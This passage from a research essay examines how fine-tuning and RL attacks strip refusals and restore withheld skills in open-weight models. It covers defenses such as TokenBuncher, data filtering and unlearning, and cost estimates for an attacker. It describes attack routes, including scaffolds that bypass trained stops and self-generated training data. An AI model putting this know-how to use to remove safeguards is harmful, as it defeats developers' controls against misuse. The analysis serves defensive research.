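| SFT, medium learning rate | 38.3% | 33.2% | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| SFT, high learning rate | 44.0% | 49.4% | 45.8% | 11.8% |
| RL | 45.0% | 89.2% | 57.1% | 65.3% |

The last column uses a version of WMDP with questions the researchers rewrote to make the malicious purpose explicit. An attacker using SFT had to choose between a mostly safe model and a damaged one, whereas RL produced a harmful model that kept its abilities. RL with LoRA gave a similar result.

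The comparison may make SFT look slightly worse than it is, because its answers came from a fixed dataset and better answers might have done less damage. Trajectories from a strong agent would be better training data, so an attacker using SFT to train an agent may not face as severe a tradeoff. But the RL result matters a great deal for CTRAP and SEAM, which rely on harmful training to ruin the model.

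RepNoise and CTRAP did little against RL. Feng and colleagues report that RepNoise reduced harmful answers by an average of 2.7% and CTRAP by 10.1%, compared with 52.4% for TokenBuncher, the defense they designed for RL. Their detailed results show a wider gap. Averaged over three models, four RL algorithms and two sets of harmful requests, undefended models gave harmful answers about 63% of the time after the attack, compared with 62% with RepNoise, 57% with SEAM, 55% with CTRAP and less than 1% with TokenBuncher. The older defenses lost their protection within 50 steps.

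### Removing the variety that RL needs

TokenBuncher lowers the model's entropy, the quantity that TAR raises. Before release, the developer runs RL on harmful questions and rewards the model for low entropy, until it gives nearly the same refusal every time. An attacker's attempts then all get the same score, and the update has nothing to reinforce. In the example above, if the model read the error message only 0.1% of the time instead of 25%, 99.6% of groups of four would contain no success. Feng and colleagues also prove that the size of the gradient is at most C · √H, where H is the model's average entropy on the attacker's questions and C is a constant that depends on the rewards and the network. The gradient therefore approaches zero as H does, whatever the rewards are.

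An attacker can try to restore the variety by rewarding high entropy as well as harmful answers. This worked against low entropy alone, raising harmful answers on one set of requests to 44.8%, about the same as for an undefended model. TokenBuncher therefore has a second part, which spreads 1% of the probability at random over tokens that the refusal doesn't use, so that training that makes unlikely tokens more likely produces nonsense. With this part included, the same attack got harmful answers 0.2% of the time and cut the model's mathematics score to 58.4%.

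The protection also survived 500 steps of RL, larger groups and more random sampling. It was weaker against harmful requests unlike those the developer had trained on. For example, harmful answers reached about 14% when requests were wrapped in role-play. Adding some of these unfamiliar requests to the developer's training data removed this weakness.

This is one of the strongest results for any defense built into a model's weights, but the defense protects only against training on harmful questions. The defended model improved at school mathematics under ordinary RL about as much as the undefended one, so it would probably improve at repairing programs too.

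To stop agentic training, the developer would have to lower entropy in agentic situations instead. A refusal is easy to make uniform because one good refusal is enough. An agent has to explore, and even a tool-like model needs some variety, since there are many good ways to write a function or explain an error. The most plausible target is the single decision of whether to continue after reading a tool result. The developer could train the model to always stop there and return control to the user. An attacker's attempts would then all end after one action and fail in the same way, while users with bounded requests would lose very little.

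I doubt this would hold for long. A scaffold could ignore the stop and send the tool result back as a new request for advice. The model would answer with its usual variety, and RL could start rewarding the better answers. Low entropy is also harder to maintain over long attempts. If a model departs from its most likely token 0.1% of the time, a 50-token refusal has about a 5% chance of containing a departure, while 5,000 tokens of agent output would almost certainly contain one.

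In the closest experiment, by Jang and colleagues, models trained to avoid high-scoring actions resisted RL until SFT on harmless examples undid the effect.

### When there is nothing to reward

A defender who managed to remove the skill completely would have an advantage against RL, which needs some successes to reward. Shen and colleagues note that a model that starts too weak mostly fails, and so improves slowly or not at all. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem in safety training, where the training signal can fade while the model's behavior is still unsafe.

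This advantage can be very large for long tasks. Each RL run in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* made 10,240 attempts (80 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts per task). If a task takes 20 actions, and the model gets each one right half the time and can't recover from a mistake, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. A run of that size would have only about a 1% chance of producing even one success.

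By the same arithmetic, an attacker may need little help to get RL started. If some training raises the chance of a correct action from 50% to 80%, the model completes 1.2% of its attempts, about 12,000 times the previous rate. It still fails almost every task, but the RL run starts with enough successes to learn from. Demonstrations therefore only have to raise the success rate enough for RL to take over.

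*CaPtain* (2026) followed this route with agents that control robots. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, initially scored 0% in the project's software. The project fine-tuned it on about 26,000 examples, mostly trajectories generated by other AI agents, and then switched to RL. The training skipped turns where an agent kept failing or got stuck in a loop. The model had never seen this software's tools and formats, so its initial score doesn't show that it lacked agentic skill. The fine-tuning also used far more than a few examples.

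Other evidence on how many examples a model needs to get started is indirect. Chung and colleagues' mathematics model needed very few, but it had once had the skill. *DEEPRUBRIC* used only three GPU-hours for SFT, compared with 750 for RL. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026), a paper on choosing trajectories for coding agents, says that RL for such agents typically still relies on strong SFT beforehand. *Agentic-DPO* points out that demonstrations cover only situations the expert reached, and a weaker model will get into others. RL covers those other situations, which is why the two methods work well together.

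An attacker could also begin with shorter tasks and lengthen them as the model improved. If each action succeeds half the time, a model completes a three-action task one time in eight, so most groups of eight attempts would include a success. Another technique, from *Rethinking GRPO*, adds reference answers to the training when the attempts no longer differ. The paper uses safe answers, but an attacker could use demonstrations in the same way.

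TokenBuncher partly resists an attacker who starts with SFT. Feng and colleagues trained a defended model on harmful answers for up to 2,000 steps and then applied RL. Harmfulness returned, but the model's mathematical ability declined, and adding part of SEAM's loss to the defense made the decline steeper. That decline should concern someone who wants a capable harmful model, but it is less of an obstacle to someone training on good trajectories, which exercise those abilities.

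All this makes RL a poor first step for an attacker whose model truly lacks the skill. That limitation offers little protection overall, because attackers can easily get demonstrations to train on. How well such training would work on a model that never learned the skill in pretraining is a separate question.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The most thorough published case of agentic RL as an attack on an open model is OpenAI's. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the company fine-tuned a nearly finished version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff, good RL software and a seven-figure computing budget.

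They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and after a little tuning of the settings, the model kept its score on a test of graduate-level science. For biology, they then trained it to reason, search the web and read the results over many steps. Its scores rose substantially on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused. But it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on only one of the four internal tests, by one point. On four outside tests, the two models were about level on average.

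The cybersecurity results were much weaker. Wallace and colleagues gave the model a terminal and trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. Its score on harder, held-out challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a long chain of steps, every model they tested scored zero unless it received hints. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts, and letting the model choose the best of several possible next actions, added no more than four percentage points.

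Most of the model's failures came from managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with cybersecurity. It lacked the persistence and judgement that a safeguard against agentic training would try to withhold. An expensive attempt at RL didn't supply them, which is somewhat encouraging for defenders.

The gpt-oss study is limited evidence, however. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive agentic training, and Wallace and colleagues think this is why further training achieved so little. A tool-like model wouldn't have had those earlier gains, so the first round of agentic training should help it more. The 264 challenges were also few and narrow compared with the data people now use to train coding agents. And gpt-oss had ordinary refusal training with no tamper-resistant defense, so the study didn't measure how well such a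 defense would have done. Its clearest finding is that RL almost completely removed refusal from a capable model, as it did from Feng and colleagues' smaller models.

### Getting an agent without changing the weights

Someone who wants a model to act as an agent can also put examples in the prompt. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) did this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated apps for everyday tasks such as sending emails and making payments. For each new task, they retrieved the most similar task from a collection of solved ones and showed the model the full trajectory of that solved task. The agent's success rate was 29 percentage points higher than with no example, and 16 points higher than with a fixed example written by a person.

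They also tried showing short excerpts chosen for the current step. The software compared the model's latest written reasoning with the reasoning in the stored trajectories and appended the closest passages to the prompt. With both full trajectories and excerpts, untrained agents were competitive with most of the best trained agents on this benchmark.

Collecting the examples took little human work. A model attempted the training tasks, a program checked the results, and each success became an example for later attempts. After several rounds, the model had solved more than 95% of the tasks. The main drawback is the running cost. Each extra full trajectory added about 100,000 input tokens to every task, though the excerpts added very little. Someone running an agent many thousands of times might find it cheaper to train one.

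This approach bypasses tamper resistance because it doesn't change the weights. Kuo and colleagues found the same gap in defenses meant to preserve refusal, which attackers could often get past without fine-tuning. Developers can't easily close this gap, because users with bounded requests also want a model that can follow an example.

Prompting could make later training easier too. If a protected model can succeed with an example in its prompt, an attacker could collect the successful attempts, delete the examples from the prompts, and use what remains as trajectories for SFT. The model would then be producing its own training data, so the attacker wouldn't need a stronger agent to copy. This is an inference, because Gupta and colleagues didn't test protected models. It is fairly strong for a model that has merely learned to stop early, but much weaker for one that can't judge what to do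 next, because an example helps only as long as the new task resembles it.

Tools can make up for missing knowledge in a similar way. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, from August 2026, measured this with a small Qwen model. On a benchmark about public figures, unlearning with NPO lowered the model's recall of the facts it was supposed to forget from 57.7 to 44.6. Access to search and other tools raised it to 68.6, above the original model's score without tools. On a benchmark about books, unlearning lowered the score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools raised it to 29.8.

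The paper's RL defense, which discourages the model from looking up such answers, lowered the score on public figures from 68.6 to 47.5. That is still slightly above the 44.6 the model scored without tools. The model also lost some related knowledge it was supposed to keep. In the test, whoever deploys the model controls the prompts and tools but doesn't retrain it.

This failure is less of a threat to a developer who wants to hold back agentic skill than to one who wants to hold back facts. A search engine can return a missing date, but it can't easily detect that an agent's plan has stopped working and that the agent should try something else. The exception is a tool that is itself a capable agent. A scaffold could query another open-weight model for what to do at every step, but then that model would be doing the work the safeguard was meant to prevent, and the protected model would add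 little.

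## Would a model that never learned the skill be harder to convert?

The defenses so far are meant to remove an ability the model already has. A developer could instead leave the relevant material out of pretraining. A model that has never seen texts about a subject has no hidden knowledge of it, so an attacker has to supply the content rather than uncover it. Distilling an unlearned model into fresh weights has a similar effect, but filtering the pretraining data is more direct.

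### Keeping biology out of a language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without hazardous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text.

Both filters used a list of key terms that Llama 3.3 70B extracted from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. The stronger filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weaker filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a small classifier trained to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology, which reduced deletions in that stage to 4.96%.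 Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and didn't reduce the models' general knowledge.

The attack was two passes through the same forget set, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs trained all the weights and two used LoRA. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the two versions of circuit breaking that O'Brien and colleagues compared them with. Circuit breaking is an unlearning method that trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text point in a direction unrelated to their original one. An earlier comparison had found it to be the most tamper-resistant method available.

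In a second test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models knew no more hazardous biology than before. This is good evidence that the filtered models really lacked the knowledge, which would help explain why filtering lasted.

However, the filter had only a modest amount of knowledge to keep out. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model until it reached 50% on WMDP biology, where always picking the longest answer scores 46%. To correct for this, they dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, but the filter would still have had more knowledge to keep out of a more capable model. All the reported attacks used the same learning rate, and the researchers acknowledge that other attacks might work better.

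Filtering also did not stop a model from using facts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstract, and combining it with filtering gave the best results across the other attacks. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

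Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a smaller advantage for filtering over unlearning. They filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on medical articles until the models predicted such text as well as one trained on unfiltered data. For the largest model, undoing the removal of whole documents took only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing the removal of individual medical tokens took 13 times as many.

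The two studies measured different things, which may explain part of the gap. The RMU model improved steeply at the start of fine-tuning, while the filtered models improved gradually. A test that measures the time to full recovery includes the slow last stretch, so it hides much of that early difference. The difference would still matter to an attacker who needs only partial recovery.

### What recovery costs when the data are public

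In October 2026, a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published a less encouraging result. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models that learn from protein sequences the way a language model learns from text. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and the team trained them with and without viral proteins in the data.

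The filter was effective and selective. One test measured how well the models' rankings of mutations by their effect on a protein correlated with laboratory measurements. In the 3-billion-parameter model, filtering lowered the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124 and left it almost unchanged on other proteins. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses. The effect also grew with model size.

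Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored the lost performance at every model size within 1.4 billion tokens. Restoring the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common data-center chip, and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. A model 100 times larger would cost less than $8,000 to restore if it needed the same number of tokens, but that number rose with model size in their experiments, so the real figure could be higher.

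This conflicts with *Deep Ignorance* less than it seems to. O'Brien and colleagues say their models withstood 10,000 steps of training. Maiwald and colleagues treat the same number of steps as roughly enough to undo the filter, and estimate that such a run costs about $50. The protein attack used more than four times as many tokens, so it was also a harder test.

The remaining disagreement is about how hard it is to get training data. Maiwald and colleagues leave out the cost of finding suitable sequences. They consider this reasonable because most of the relevant protein data is public, but note that it may not hold for other kinds of model. O'Brien and colleagues agree that a few thousand more training steps would cost an attacker very little, but expect good training data to be the bottleneck. WMDP's datasets and test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless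 stand-in for dangerous material. So how well filtering protects a fact depends mainly on how hard it is for an attacker to get that fact elsewhere.

Other work on biological models fits this reading. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering slows or deters adversaries but does not block them. It cites an experiment on Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Fine-tuning the model on 110 sequences from harmful human viruses partly restored the abilities the developers had tried to withhold.

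### Which abilities a filter can find

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering training data can keep out precise knowledge, because this comes from a small subset of documents. They don't expect it to prevent propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can show without precise knowledge. They examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that these were not consistently harder to fine-tune than unfiltered ones. Casper and colleagues reach a similar view in their review, adding that filtering seems durable for entire fields of science or engineering but not for narrower scientific topics.

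Agentic skill fits neither category well. Unlike a propensity, it requires competence. But the hypothesis depends on the unwanted material being concentrated in a few documents, and the material that teaches planning and debugging is spread across many. A filter should therefore do worse against agentic skill than against hazardous biology.

Rathi and Radford point to a related weakness in their method. Their classifier finds text about medicine, whereas an ideal filter would find the text that makes a model better at medicine. For a body of knowledge, these are mostly the same text, but a passage can teach persistence without mentioning it. A small amount of text that the filter misses can also be enough to teach a skill. They note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from short phrases quoted in those documents.

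In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained 800-million-parameter models on data filtered to remove specialist subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. When only half the training data had labels, the filter missed the unlabelled specialist text, and the resulting models predicted specialist text as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training.

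Their own method, GRAM, reduced that figure to 60%. It stores what the model learns from labelled specialist text in separate blocks of weights, which the developer can delete before release. Similar unlabelled text then tends to train the same blocks. A developer could try this with trajectories and debugging records, but Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when the unwanted ability overlaps heavily with wanted ones.

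The protein study includes a small example of such overlap. Predicting the effects of mutations is partly a skill, because what a model learns from one group of proteins can improve its predictions for another. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. On a separate set of viral measurements, unrelated to the training data, the fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap. The filter still made a difference, because the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model. But fine-tuning restored part of the filtered model's ability without using any of the material that the filter had removed.

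### Agents from models that had hardly seen one

Ordinary pretraining data contain few agent trajectories but many records of people doing what agents do. On a programming forum, someone posts an error, tries a suggestion, reports a different error and tries again. To predict the next post, a model has to learn which attempts tend to follow which errors. Repair manuals break a long job into steps and explain what to check when one fails. A project's history of code changes shows mistakes followed by corrections.

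If a developer removed only the trajectories, all of this would remain. The model would have learned what people do after a failed test, but it would have had little training in doing the same through tool calls.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much that practice matters. The researchers, at NVIDIA, were trying to build better agents. Their starting model, a version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, had seen almost no agent interactions in pretraining. They fine-tuned it on data aimed mainly at agentic work, either directly or after an extra training stage of 100 billion tokens. The data for that stage came mostly from software projects, with or without a small share of agent trajectories. The table shows the percentage of real bug reports solved on SWE-bench Verified.

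| Extra stage before SFT | After 33 billion tokens of SFT | After 100 billion tokens of SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 59.7% |
| Software data without trajectories | 56.1% | 60.5% |
| Software data with trajectories | 57.9% | 63.5% |

A model with almost no earlier exposure to agents therefore became a good coding agent, and the lack of exposure lowered its score on this test by at most about four points. The difference was larger on a version of the test that covers several programming languages. After the shorter SFT, the model solved 48.6% of those tasks without the extra stage and 56.8% with the full version of that stage.

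These results don't show that conversion is quick. Even the shorter SFT used about 100 times as many tokens as the attack on the filtered biology models, and Singhal and colleagues didn't report scores for smaller amounts. They include trajectories because ordinary software data lack multi-step tool use and recovery from failures, and the trajectories produced most of the gain from the extra stage. They also cite earlier work in which Kimi-Dev, a coding model, needed far less SFT after similar preparation. Leaving out trajectories probably makes a model slower to convert, but the model still has a basis for the skill.

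A developer could go further and also remove the forum threads and code. *Introducing talkie* describes a model close to this extreme, with 13 billion parameters and trained only on text from before 1931, so it had never read about digital computers. Someone later fine-tuned it on 100,000 trajectories of agents repairing software. According to Hugging Face's *talkie-1930-coder*, the resulting model solved an average of 20 out of 446 real bug reports, or 4.48%.

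That is a poor agent, but its low score is only weak evidence that radical filtering works. Featherless AI's *talkie-web-coder* gives a score of only 5.75% for a model with the same architecture that had trained on web text and then on similar trajectories. Both scores are too low for the comparison to show much about how far the missing background held the older model back. It is still striking that trajectories alone taught a model with no knowledge of computers to fix any bugs, and those few successes might give RL something to reward.

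### Facts come from outside, skills can come from practice

Suppose a filtered model has no information about a number that could take any of 1,024 values. Someone has to supply ten bits before the model can know it. RL doesn't remove this requirement, because a pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit per attempt and has to come from someone who already knows the number.

Repairing a program also requires information that the model lacks, but the computer can supply it. In the earlier example, the agent fixing a monthly report didn't need to know in advance that `calendar.monthrange` returns two values, because the failed test revealed this. Over many such tasks, RL can reinforce the habit of reading the error message and changing the code accordingly, without anyone having to write down how to do it.

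The *DeepSWE* project reports that 200 steps of RL training raised a coding agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42.2%. The agent got a reward only when it submitted a final answer that passed all the tests. It could already solve almost a quarter of the tasks before this training, so the result is strong evidence that practice improves a partial skill, but no evidence that it creates one from nothing. A filter that removed only trajectories would probably leave a partial skill.

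A model's lack of an ability is a safeguard when finding out what works is slow or expensive, which can be true of both facts and skills. Discovering an unknown fact about a pathogen takes a laboratory, trained staff and months of experiments. A laboratory technique is a skill, and it is about as hard to practice without the equipment. Software agents are close to the worst case for the defender, since a computer can run thousands of attempts in parallel and check each one automatically.

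### What an attacker would pay

An attacker often needs almost no resources to restore a suppressed ability. Teaching a model an ability it never learned takes data as well as computing, and the balance between the two varies a great deal.

| What the model lacks | Data the attacker needs | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, O'Brien and colleagues | Expert texts; the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make | About $50 for 10,000 steps |
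| Viral proteins, Maiwald and colleagues | Public sequences | $47 to $79 |
| Agent trajectories, Singhal and colleagues | 33 billion tokens of mostly agentic examples | Very roughly $2,000, perhaps several times more |

The last figure is an estimate based on the usual rule that training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, so training on 33 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ calculations. At the same price per calculation, that would cost 25 times the upper estimate for restoring the largest protein model. The real cost would be higher because training on long trajectories uses the chips less efficiently.

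Teaching a model the skill therefore takes much more compute than teaching it the facts, which helps the defender a little. The availability of data helps the attacker, because other people have already produced the training examples. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* is a public set of 258,000 coding-agent trajectories, and an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters reached 59.4% on SWE-bench Verified after training on them. Smaller models need less hardware. *mini-coder* fine-tuned models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 400,000 trajectories, and models of that size fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Both projects started from Qwen 3 models, which were probably closer to being agents than a filtered model would be.

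An attacker who continued with RL would have to pay for that as well. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, the runs described earlier for a 9-billion-parameter coding agent would cost about $700 to $1,600 each. Scarce expertise could raise the cost of agents in fields that have no public trajectories and no program that can check the work. For coding agents, an attacker could probably spend less than the published costs, because these projects were trying to build the best agent they could, and a useful one may take much less training.
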